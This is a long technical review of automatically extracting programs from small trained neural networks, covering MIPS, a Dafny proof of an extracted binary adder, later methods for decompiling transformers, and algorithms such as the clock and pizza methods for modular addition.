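The second step is sensitive to small training errors. A network that remembers the previous item has to copy one hidden number into another, and no mixture can make a copying table diagonal. The Jordan form therefore permits some 1s just above the diagonal. But a trained network copies only approximately. Suppose *W* should have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and training leaves 0.0001 in place of the bottom-left zero. A textbook calculation would then diagonalize the table, using a mixture whose inverse contains entries of 50, which would magnify every small error. MIPS avoids this by treating deviations as large as 0.7 as zero.

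Without the normalizers, the program that MIPS extracted for the sum of the last five items had five variables, each computed from several of the others with constants such as 190 and 480. After normalization, the program kept the last five items in five variables and added them up. For some tasks, Michaud and colleagues could not extract a working program without this step.

The first four normalizers leave the network's outputs essentially unchanged, but quantization alters them because it rounds weights, for example from 0.995 to 1.

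### From scattered points to bits and whole numbers

A program works with exact values, but a network's hidden state can be any point in space, so MIPS runs the trained network on many examples, records every hidden state, and looks for a pattern in the points. For the binary adder, 10,000 recorded points fell into four tight clusters. Two bits are enough to label four clusters, and these bits turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry.

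In tasks with whole numbers, the points form a grid, usually skewed and with gaps. MIPS has to find the grid from the points. With one hidden number, suppose the recorded states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between them are 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6, and the largest number that divides all of these exactly is 1.5. So the spacing is 1.5, and the offset is 0.2:

- 1.7 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.2
- 3.2 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2
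- 6.2 = 1.5 × 4 + 0.2
- 7.7 = 1.5 × 5 + 0.2

MIPS can now replace the states with the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. State 3 would be 4.7, a value that never came up in the examples.

MIPS finds the spacing with Euclid's algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Noise makes this harder. If two distances that should be 1.5 and 3 come out as 1.52 and 2.97, the successive remainders are 1.45, 0.07, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the algorithm would return a meaningless spacing of 0.01. It has to stop when a remainder is small enough to count as zero. A cutoff of 0.1 gives a spacing of 1.45, close to the true 1.5. Since the right cutoff depends on the network, MIPS tries a range from 0.001 to 1 and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data. With two or more hidden numbers, it applies the same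 idea to areas or volumes.

When the update is linear, the grid can be read directly from the weights. In the disguised network above, *V* is (1, 1), *WV* is (1, 2), and *W*²*V* is (0, 0). Every hidden state is therefore the current item times (1, 1) plus the previous item times (1, 2), and earlier inputs have no effect.

For bits, MIPS also has to decide which cluster stands for which combination of bits. It tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Two bits have 24 possible assignments, three have 40,320, and four have about 21 trillion. Brute force quickly becomes impractical, so a larger network would need a better way to label its states.

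### From lookup tables to formulas

Once the hidden states have labels, the network becomes a finite state machine, and *f* and *g* become lookup tables. The adder's update table has 16 rows, one for each combination of four states and four pairs of input bits. MIPS then uses symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces the table.

For bits, a correct formula always exists, because one can list every combination that gives 1 and join the cases with "or". MIPS compares this formula with other correct ones and keeps the shortest. If a table of whole numbers is linear, MIPS fits the coefficients and rounds them. Otherwise it tries formulas of up to six symbols until one matches 100 rows. These formulas are built from the variables, constants and ten operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value. If none matches, MIPS inserts a placeholder formula and the program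 gives wrong answers. Finally, MIPS puts the formulas into a template that loops over the input.

Some of the programs are hard to read. The one for the running total of a list starts with a variable at 884, subtracts each item from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable. The 884 is an artifact of how MIPS numbered the grid. The program for the AND of two bits uses a six-clause formula where a programmer would write `c and d`. Part of that formula depends on a bit left over from the previous position, although this never affects the output.

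In one of the physics tasks, the network receives a series of pushes on a weight attached to a spring and has to output the weight's position after each one. The task's rule updates a force, a velocity and a position in turn. The extracted program has two variables, *a* and *b*, which start at 64 and 57. At each step, the new *a* is *a* + *b* − *x* − 57, the new *b* is 121 − *a*, and the output is 64 minus the new *a*. One push of 1 gives the outputs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, which then repeat, as a spring's motion should. The two variables encode the last two positions, which is enough to work out the next one, so the program is right and has one variable fewer than the textbook version. But a reader would have to do some algebra to discover that it describes a spring. That wouldn't stop a proof checker from verifying the program, but it may make the program harder to learn physics from.

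### The extracted binary adder

The adder is the best of the 32 programs. It reads two binary numbers of ten digits each, lowest digit first. With clearer names and a shorter loop, it amounts to this:

```python
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for x, y in zip(first, second):
        digits.append(x ^ y ^ carry)
        carry = int(x + y + carry > 1)
    return digits
```

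The symbol `^` means exclusive or, so each output digit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The carry becomes 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1.

To add 3 and 1, write 3 as 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, and 1 as 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The program goes through these steps:

| Position | Carry in | Digit of 3 | Digit of 1 | Output digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
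| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0, 0, 1 followed by zeros, which is 4 with the lowest digit first. The method is the one children learn at school, but in base two, and engineers call a circuit that uses it a ripple-carry adder. The network learned to carry during training, without being given the idea, because a network that reads one digit at a time has to store some information about the earlier digits, and the carry is the least it can store.

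### Which tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the Python program got every answer right. MIPS solved 32 of the 62. The journal version also lists which part of MIPS should handle each task, so one can sort the results by the kind of formula involved:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Boolean (on bits) | 15 | 10 | 7 |
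| Other, found by search | 27 | 5 | 9 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 32 | 30 |

MIPS is very good at linear rules and poor at most others. Fourteen of the 32 tasks it solved involve copying a recent item or adding up earlier ones. The tasks it failed include addition in bases 3 to 7, finding the most common number so far, and dividing a binary number by 3, 5 or 7.

MIPS also failed to extract a program for finding the largest number so far, the example from the start of this report, although the network learned the task perfectly with one hidden number. The failure probably came from the search for formulas. MIPS had no operation for the larger of two numbers. Its other operations can express this as *a* + (*b* − *a*) × *H*(*b* − *a*), where *H* is a step function that gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, but that formula takes ten symbols and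 the search stopped at six. Adding the missing operation would be an easy fix, but the failure suggests that MIPS depends on somebody guessing in advance which operations a network will use.

The overall success rate of 52% doesn't mean much, because it depends on a list of tasks that the researchers wrote by hand. They favoured rules that they expected this type of network to learn, and kept at most six tasks from any family of similar ones. The rate would have been higher with more sums on the list and lower with more modular arithmetic. They also excluded every task on which no network reached perfect accuracy, which was reasonable because they wanted to measure extraction, not learning. But replacing networks with code requires both training and extraction to work, and the results on the 62 tasks show only how often extraction succeeds after training has succeeded.

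The researchers also already knew an algorithm for every task, so the experiment couldn't test whether MIPS can discover new ones. They point out that it could in principle, since it learns without any human code. That possibility is the main reason to want such a method.

### The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo

Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. It solved 30, and MIPS solved 32. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

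For each task, GPT-4 Turbo saw a single example, an input list of ten items with its correct output, while each MIPS network trained on between 41 and 82 million examples. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts to guess the rule and write the code, and one success was enough. Ten items aren't always enough to determine a rule, and some of GPT-4 Turbo's results look like luck. It found the sum of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not the sum of the last two or three. It managed addition in base 6 but not in base 3, 4, 5 or 7.

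The researchers said the benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than a language model, which can write far more complicated programs than any of these. They wanted to know whether MIPS could add anything to what language models could do, and in early 2024 it could. Lad, one of the paper's lead authors, described MIPS in his master's thesis as "outperforming GPT-4" on the 13 tasks, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

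There seems to be no published rerun of the 62 tasks with current language models. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) took most of its tasks from this benchmark to test a method that extracts programs from a special kind of transformer, but it copied MIPS's scores from the 2024 paper and did not test a language model. I expect a current model with a few dozen examples per task to solve nearly all of them, because the rules are short and familiar. The 13 tasks that only MIPS solved therefore reflect what language models could do in January 2024. A fair test today would need tasks that a network can learn but a language model can't write code for, and it isn't obvious how to find many that are also small enough for MIPS.

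### Two ways the extraction broke down

MIPS assumes that the trained network implements a finite state machine with distinct, countable states. Michaud and colleagues found that this assumption fails in two main ways.

Noise is one reason MIPS fails. In some networks the hidden states nearly form a grid, but with enough noise that MIPS assigns a few points to the wrong place. The lookup table then has some wrong entries, and no short formula reproduces it exactly. This happened on the task of subtracting the previous item's absolute value from the current item's. A person can see the rule in such a table despite the mistakes, but MIPS rejects a formula that misses even one of the 100 rows it checks. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the correct formula has only about a 37% chance of passing. The researchers suggest training on a smaller range of numbers, and one could also let the search tolerate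 a few errors. But a tolerant search may accept a formula that is wrong in rare cases, which a proof is supposed to cover.

The other is that a network may use a hidden number as a continuous quantity. For example, a network might read bits and keep a fading total, in which each new state is 0.9 times the old one plus the new bit. After three bits the state can be 0, 0.81, 0.9, 1, 1.71, 1.81, 1.9 or 2.71. After ten bits there are 1,024 possible states, crowded together without any useful spacing, so there is no grid to find. Michaud and colleagues blame continuous quantities for the failures on the majority tasks, where the network has to output the most common number so far. They suggest adding ordinary decimal variables to the programs.

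This second problem seems more serious for the larger plan. A short exact program could still express what the noisy networks were doing, but that may not be true of a network that relies on continuous quantities. Language models handle matters of degree, such as how likely a word is or how formal a sentence sounds, so there is little reason to expect most of their internal states to be bits and whole numbers.

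Some failures don't fit neatly into either category. MIPS extracted a program for adding up numbers modulo 3 (keeping only the remainder after division by 3), but it failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. The formula for 8 is no more complicated than the one for 3, so the networks were presumably the problem. Three bits are enough to store a remainder modulo 8, but the smallest network found for this task had 67 hidden numbers, even though the training procedure searched for simple networks.

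### How small the networks were

Among the 32 tasks MIPS solved, the largest hidden state has 7 numbers, in the network that adds up the last seven items. The largest across all 62 tasks has 81 numbers, in the network for dithering, which MIPS did not solve. Dithering turns a row of grey pixels into black and white ones while keeping the total brightness about the same.

One can estimate the number of weights from the layer sizes that Michaud and colleagues report. The two versions of their paper disagree about whether the hidden layer belongs to the update function or the output function, and the extracted programs fit the journal version, which puts it in the update function. On that reading:

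| Network | Hidden numbers | Approximate parameters | Solved by MIPS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Binary addition | 2 | 33 | Yes |
| Sum of last seven items | 7 | 71 | Yes |
| Parity of last two bits | 1 | 919 | Yes |
| Addition modulo 8 | 67 | 18,000 | No |
| Dithering | 81 | 27,000 | No |

Of the 32 solved tasks, half have networks with at most 13 parameters, and 30 have networks with at most 71. The parity network has 919 parameters because of the search order, but its hidden state is only one number. Tegmark put the size of a large language model at about a trillion parameters, roughly a billion times as many as the largest network from which MIPS extracted a program.

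Parameter counts partly exaggerate the difficulty of extending this method to language models, because nobody proposes to run this exact procedure on one, but they also leave out two obstacles. Each MIPS network does one task, which a person chose and supplied the correct answers for. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, and someone would have to separate them before extracting any. It is also usually a transformer, which has no single hidden state that it passes from step to step.

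The sizes help to explain the modest tone of the journal version. Its introduction discusses two common reasons for thinking that formal verification of powerful AI is unattainable: networks seem too messy to verify, and converting them into code seems too laborious. Michaud and colleagues present MIPS as a proof of principle that fully automatic extraction is "not impossible", and they say they are not trying to beat other ways of writing programs. By that standard the experiment succeeded, since one working example refutes a claim of impossibility. The early 2024 preprint had already called the work a modest first step, but it presented MIPS mainly as a new method of program synthesis and discussed provably safe AI near the end, as an aspiration.

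The journal version also gives more credit to earlier research. It cites papers going back to 1995 on extracting finite state machines from recurrent networks. MIPS goes further by converting the states into variables and formulas. This is an advance because a state machine soon becomes unreadable. A running total of ten numbers between 0 and 99 can take 991 values, so its transition table would have 99,100 entries, while the formula takes one line.

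### What the Dafny proof covers

Michaud and colleagues formally verified one of the 32 programs, the binary adder. This took some manual work. They translated the Python into Dafny and added the conditions, loop invariants and intermediate assertions that Dafny needed to complete the proof. The Dafny version is 113 lines long, compared with about a dozen for the original program. They wrote that this work should ideally be automatic. Language models can now write many Dafny proofs of this size, so writing them no longer looks like the main obstacle.

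The specification treats each input as a 10-bit number, adds the two with Dafny's built-in arithmetic, and requires the program to return the same ten digits. Dafny's 10-bit arithmetic drops any carry out of the last position. So the theorem is that the program adds correctly when the total is at most 1,023, and otherwise returns the total minus 1,024. For example, 1,023 + 1 gives 0. Dropping the carry is normal in computer arithmetic, but it makes the theorem narrower than the paper's statement that the program correctly adds "any binary numbers".

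With ten digits, the adder has only 1,048,576 possible input pairs, which an ordinary computer could test in seconds, so the proof adds little confidence in this particular adder. It is more useful as a demonstration, because the same kind of proof also works when there are too many inputs to test. A 32-bit adder has about 1.8 × 10^19 input pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

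A smaller gap remains between the Python and Dafny programs. The Dafny version uses true and false in place of 1 and 0 and writes each digit straight into the result. A reader can see by comparing them that the two programs match, but Dafny didn't check that.

### Proving the program and proving the network

The larger gap is between the program and the network it came from, because the theorem covers only the Dafny program. The extraction could introduce differences when quantization changes weights, when the grid search moves each hidden state to the nearest grid point, and when the formula search checks a limited number of rows. Michaud and colleagues tested whether the finished program solved the task, but they did not prove that it always gives the same output as the network.

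The networks were not exact. They counted as perfect if their answers were right on at least one test batch, evidently after rounding. The network for the sum of the last seven items had a test loss equivalent to an error of about 0.25 on a typical output. The program derived from it is exact, so a proof about the program would overstate the network's precision.

Quantization can also hide a flaw. Suppose a network keeps a running total but multiplies that total by 0.999 at every step instead of 1. For ten items of 9 each, it gives 89.6, which rounds to the correct answer of 90. MIPS rounds 0.999 to 1 and extracts a program that simply adds. One could prove that program correct for lists of any length, but for twenty items of 9 each, the network gives 178.3 when the right answer is 180.

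As with the list function, such mismatches matter only if the network stays in use, not if the program replaces it. The journal version blurs the two cases by saying that researchers should transform AI models into verifiable programs to ensure that the models truly implement their intended functions. Verifying the program shows that the program implements the function, but not that the model does.

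For the adder, one could have determined whether the network and the program always agree, most crudely by running both on all 1,048,576 pairs and comparing the outputs. The random test batch of 65,536 examples covered at most a sixteenth of the pairs, and a network that was wrong on exactly one pair would have passed such a batch about 94% of the time.

A better method would cover inputs of any length. The hidden states of the adder network fall into four clusters, so one could draw a region around each cluster and check two things. First, from every point in a region, each of the four possible pairs of input bits must lead to a point in the region given by the program's table. Second, every point in a region must give an output that rounds to the right digit. This requires 16 checks of the update function and four of the output function, and an automatic solver could probably do them all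 for a network with 33 parameters. If the starting state lies in the right region and every check succeeds, then by induction the network and the program agree at every step.

Michaud and colleagues report neither check. The second would not work for the running total. Its hidden states spread over a growing range, so small errors can build up from one step to the next, as they do with the weight of 0.999.

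## Extracting programs from transformers

Michaud and colleagues listed four next steps for MIPS: applying it to transformers instead of recurrent networks, handling decimals as well as whole numbers, scaling to larger networks, and automating verification. Researchers have since tried all four on a modest scale. The studies described here come from outside Tegmark's group, though one is from another MIT group.

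Extending this work to transformers matters most because language models are transformers. MIPS can't be run directly on a transformer, which keeps a list of numbers at each position rather than a single hidden state that can be tabulated. Each layer has several attention mechanisms, called heads, that add to these lists, and a small feed-forward network that then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

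### A language that matches a transformer's operations

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once, starting with two variables that hold the item at each position and the position's number. The operation `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, as an attention head does. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of some value over the positions paired with it. Other operations change the value at each position separately, as the feed-forward network does.

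Suppose the task is to label each item in the list 1, 5, 1, 2 with the number of times it occurs. Selecting every position that holds an equal item gives the first and third positions for each 1, and only the item's own position for the 5 and the 2. Counting the selected positions for each item gives 2, 1, 2, 1.

Because RASP's operations match those of a transformer, a compiler can turn a RASP program into transformer weights. David Lindner and colleagues built one and described it in *Tracr* (2023). Researchers know in advance which algorithm the compiled transformer uses, so they can check whether a tool for interpreting networks identifies it correctly. Lindner and colleagues noted that RASP can't express everything a real transformer does, and they didn't expect anyone to ever compile a full language model this way.

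Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a neural network to recover RASP programs from the weights Tracr compiles them into. They used Tracr to generate a large set of programs paired with their compiled weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals, though not always identical in text.

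This is a good result on unusually easy networks. Compiled transformers contain only the components the program needs, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), and their heads attend in an all-or-nothing way. Training rarely produces networks like this. Even getting a known algorithm into realistic weights is difficult. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained new transformers to carry out the same computations as the compiled versions of 30 RASP programs, but with more natural weights, and only 8 of the 30 passed their check.

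### Training a transformer that is already a program

Researchers can also restrict a transformer during training so that it is easy to convert into a program afterwards. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) used three constraints to do this. Each component writes its result to its own named variable, whereas an ordinary transformer adds all the results together. Each attention head reads one variable to decide what to look for and another to decide where to find it, then copies from the closest match. Each feed-forward network is a lookup table.

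Because training can't adjust discrete choices in small steps, Friedman and colleagues train probabilities over the options for each choice and gradually sharpen them. They then keep the most probable option for each choice and print the result as Python.

In one task, the input pairs letters with numbers, such as a, 3, b, 1, a, and the network has to recall which number followed the last letter when it appeared earlier. The extracted program uses two attention heads. The first records, at every position, the item just before it. The second looks for a position whose recorded item is the current letter and copies the item there. For the final a, it copies the 3.

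They also trained these networks on standard algorithmic problems such as sorting, on text classification, and on finding names in text. They reported that the networks performed about as well as ordinary transformers of comparable size. But their accuracy figures for the algorithmic problems counted individual output positions, so an incorrectly sorted list still got credit for each number in the right place.

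Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, measured how often the whole answer was right. They trained 240 networks for each of nine tasks, with one to four layers and up to 16 heads per layer. These are some of the results for the best network on each task:

| Task | Output positions correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting occurrences | 100% | 100% |
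| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Matching two kinds of brackets | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking items by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Part of the loss comes from the constraints. Partway through training, while its choices were still soft, one addition network got 90.50% of whole answers right, but the program that Lee and colleagues extracted from it at that point got 14.16%. Changing the mix of training examples and other settings raised the score for addition to 76.30%, which is still poor for a task that ordinary code does perfectly.

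### An automatic check of an extracted program

The counting program had a perfect score on sampled tests, but Lee and colleagues checked it further. They translated the program and its specification into logical formulas and gave them to Z3, an automatic solver of the kind that Dafny relies on. Z3 found that the program failed on a list of seven 4s. It should have labelled each 4 with 7, but it answered 6.

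Because the network was readable, the researchers could see why it failed when the answer was 7. The program counted seven items correctly, but it could only output labels that had appeared in its training data, and no training example had 7 as its answer. They then tested another network of the same size on all 335,922 lists of one to seven items drawn from six symbols, and it failed on 42. A test on 2,000 lists drawn uniformly at random from that set would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

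Five networks were retrained with more examples of high counts, and all five were right on all 335,922 lists of up to seven items. For lists of that length, this is as good as a proof, and it applies to the network itself, with its choices made discrete. It doesn't extend to eight items, because the labels still come from the training data, and a list of eight 4s would presumably cause the same failure again. This is the most complete automatic verification of a learned program among these studies, but the computation needed for checking limited it to very short inputs.

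The program for ranking items by frequency was also in Python, and it was much harder to understand. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should list the items from most to least common as 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second answer and found that the program had correctly counted four 4s. It then multiplied that count by learned weights, which lowered the score for answering 3 by 8.584 and the score for answering 4 by only 1.445. The score for 3 had been slightly higher, but this left 4 well ahead. The researchers could explain individual mistakes this way, but they didn't recover the full ranking method. Most of it was in the decimal weights that add up the evidence, which are no easier to read in Python than in a network.

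### Applying the MIPS recipe to transformers

The closest successor to MIPS is the work of Zhang and colleagues, who train a transformer that stores each intermediate result as a separate number. Its attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and its feed-forward parts usually combine two numbers at a time. After training, software tests whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest recent value. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces each feed-forward part, much as MIPS does for its tables.

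For the parity of the last two bits, the formula simplifies to *x* + *p* − 2*xp*, where *x* is the current bit and *p* the previous one. This gives 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 0 when both are 1 (1 + 1 − 2).

Zhang and colleagues extracted a perfect program for 20 of the 24 tasks with whole numbers, and they list a perfect score for MIPS on 21. Both rates are inflated because the researchers left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express. The clearer gain was on five tasks with decimal numbers, which MIPS can't handle. The extracted programs' typical error was below 0.01 on these tasks, which include a moving average that gives older items less and less weight.

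Binary addition, the one program the MIT group had proved correct, was among the four failures. The program extracted for addition got 99% of test answers right. Zhang and colleagues note that their transformer may need more layers for longer sequences if a task involves passing information along the sequence, and carrying is such a task.

Constraints can also determine which algorithm a network learns. When predicting the motion of a weight on a spring, the transformer normally learned to compute each position from the previous two positions and the latest push. When Zhang and colleagues hid those two positions, it learned a different but mathematically equivalent rule, which uses the position three steps back and the last two pushes. This control is useful to a scientist who wants a law in a particular form, but it also means that a program extracted from a constrained network is weak evidence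 about how an ordinary network does the same task.

### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained each of their small transformers on one task, using standard methods without constraints. The networks had the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They had one, two or four layers and up to four heads per layer, and represented each position with 16 to 256 numbers.

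The method first rewrites the whole network in a version of RASP, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact, assuming that layer normalisation can be replaced with a fixed rescaling. Layer normalisation is a step in transformers that rescales the numbers at each position by an amount that depends on those numbers. The method works only if the network behaves almost the same after the replacement.

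Rewriting a transformer exactly as a program takes 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, but 16,201,616 for one with four layers of four heads. To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove parts of it or replace them with constants, keeping the changes that leave the predictions nearly the same. They also replace tables of learned numbers with simple rules such as "equal to" where they can. For finding the most common character in a string, the programs for both networks shrank to the same three lines, which compute how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent.

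One recovered program comes from a network that reads brackets nested at most four deep and has to say, at each point, which symbols may come next:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it averages over all the symbols read so far. This gives the fractions that are opening brackets, closing brackets, and the marker that starts every sequence. The second line uses these fractions to evaluate each possible next symbol, and the last two lines output the result.

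The network needs the start marker because an average loses the length of the sequence. The marker always occurs once, so its fraction is one divided by the length. The network allows another opening bracket only if the opening fraction minus the closing fraction is less than four times the marker's fraction. After four opening brackets, the sequence has five symbols, including the marker, so the fractions are 4/5 for opening brackets, 0 for closing brackets and 1/5 for the marker. The difference of 4/5 equals four times the marker's fraction, so the network forbids a fifth opening bracket. It allows a closing bracket whenever the opening fraction is larger than the closing fraction, and allows the sequence to end when the two are equal.

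This algorithm is not explicit in the program, because the second line calls a function that is still part of a neural network. Nothing in the library of simple rules matched that function, so Huang and colleagues inferred its rule from what it did to 11 sample inputs. Proving the program correct would require showing that the function follows the rule on every input.

The network probably isn't reliable on very long sequences. One extra bracket changes the fractions by 1/5 in a sequence of five symbols but by only 1/150 in a sequence of 150, so the function has to detect smaller differences as sequences get longer. The network got every sequence of up to 100 symbols right, and 98.3% of those with 101 to 150 symbols.

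### Which networks they could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that performed best on the longer inputs. They considered an extraction successful if the program's predictions matched the network's at every evaluated position on at least 90% of random test inputs.

By that standard, the method succeeded on 17 of 28 tasks. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, a network still worked on longer inputs, and the method extracted programs from all eight. No network did so for the other three, which were addition, parity, and copying a string with repeated symbols. The remaining 17 tasks were formal languages, in which the network has to learn which strings of symbols follow a rule. Fourteen of these networks worked on longer strings, and the method extracted programs from nine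 of them. In the other five, a fixed rescaling couldn't replace layer normalisation. Sometimes this seems to have been an accident of training, since the method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep but failed for 3.

A 90% threshold is reasonable for studying what kind of algorithm a network has learned. It is very low for safety, because the program may disagree with the network on one input in ten, and the comparison covers only a sample of inputs. MIPS programs needed a perfect score.

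The best evidence that these programs reflect something real comes from repeated training. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to find the most common character, each from different random starting weights. Pruning left seven different patterns of connections, but all ten networks gave the same program.

Networks that had learned a general rule were mostly decompilable, while those that only worked at the lengths they had trained on were not. To test whether this was because the program also had to match the network's erratic behaviour on long inputs, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and bad on long ones, and tried to match them on short inputs alone. Three became decompilable, but the other three did not, although they gave almost no wrong answers at those lengths. Safety researchers worry most about systems that behave well in tests and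 badly elsewhere, and on this evidence such systems are also the least likely to yield a short program.

### Programs for parts of a language model

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes MIT research on real language models. The researchers recorded which words each attention head attends to as the model processes simple children's stories. They then asked another language model, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text. They covered all 1,664 heads in four models, the largest a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The whole library of functions cost about $150 in fees.

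The researchers scored each function by how much its attention pattern overlapped with the head's real one. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first word and 20% to the previous word, and the function gives 100% to the first word, the overlap is 0.8 and the combined area is 1.2, so the score is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best available function scored 69% on average in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2.

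They then replaced the real patterns in the models with the functions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average when they replaced a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches. With functions of the wrong type, it rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. So the functions capture something about what the heads do.

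Comparing replacement with deletion is a more demanding test. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, replacing heads with programs worked no better than removing them until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or removed. In GPT-2, the two methods gave nearly the same results on question-answering tests until about half of the heads were replaced or removed. The heads that are easiest to describe are often ones the model can do without, and many of them attend mostly to the first word. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head.

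The functions also replace only one part of each head. They predict which tokens it attends to, while the model's own weights still determine what information it takes from those tokens and how the feed-forward networks process it. Hayes and colleagues hope to eventually describe a language model completely in symbolic form, but they acknowledge that no model's heads are fully described yet.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. Their exact rewriting wouldn't be a practical starting point, because their formula gives about 6 × 10^32 lines for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Their pruning avoids writing out every line, but nobody has shown that the remaining program would be short.

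They consider it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. When they trained a transformer to copy a list with no repeated items, they recovered the same two-step method that Friedman and colleagues found in their constrained network. The method finds where the current item appeared before and copies what came next. Researchers have found attention heads that work this way in real language models. Others have found that language models can be retrained to work without ordinary layer normalisation and lose little performance, which would remove one obstacle to trying the extraction method on them.

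In the small experiments, the researchers chose tasks with short solutions, so they could tell whether a program was right. If a bracket-matching program agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, a person can compare it with the rule and work out what went wrong on the rest. Summarizing a news article has no such rule. The only test is whether the program agrees with the model on the articles somebody tried, and if they disagree, the test doesn't show which is right.

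## Case studies of algorithms found inside networks

Arithmetic is a good test of whether researchers can explain a particular network, because they can check each step against mathematics they already understand. Tegmark's group has studied arithmetic in small networks built for the purpose and in language models that learned it from ordinary text. In these studies people did most of the work by hand and produced an explanation, whereas MIPS and its successors produce programs automatically.

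### The clock

Modular addition adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. On a 12-hour clock, *p* is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues, including Tegmark, trained small transformers on this task with *p* = 59. Each network received two numbers from 0 to 58 and scored each of the 59 possible answers.

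Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out how one such transformer does this, and Zhong and colleagues named the method the clock. The network represents each number as a point on a circle. Write θ for the angle between consecutive numbers, which is some whole number *k* of steps of 360/59 degrees. The number *a* then has the coordinates (cos θ*a*, sin θ*a*). To add *a* and *b*, the network has to find the point at the angle θ(*a* + *b*), and two identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates:

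cos θ(*a* + *b*) = cos θ*a* cos θ*b* − sin θ*a* sin θ*b*

sin θ(*a* + *b*) = sin θ*a* cos θ*b* + cos θ*a* sin θ*b*

The network compares this point with the point for each possible answer *c* by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. The same identities reduce the result to cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. Sums above 58 wrap around correctly because a full turn returns to the same point.

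The margin on one circle is small, since the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994. Trained networks use several circles with different values of *k* and add the scores. With *k* = 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores above 1.94.

Networks memorize answers before they learn this method. Nanda and colleagues split training into three phases, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists as memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. A program extracted during the first phase would mostly be a table of memorized answers.

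### The pizza

The clock algorithm requires the network to multiply a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies information by proportions that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer in which every position always gets equal attention. It still got every answer right, using an algorithm that nobody had described before.

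The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but uses the point midway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. Their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, which runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. Each of the other sums has its own line, and the area closest to each line forms two opposite pizza slices. The network only has to determine which pair of slices the midpoint falls in.

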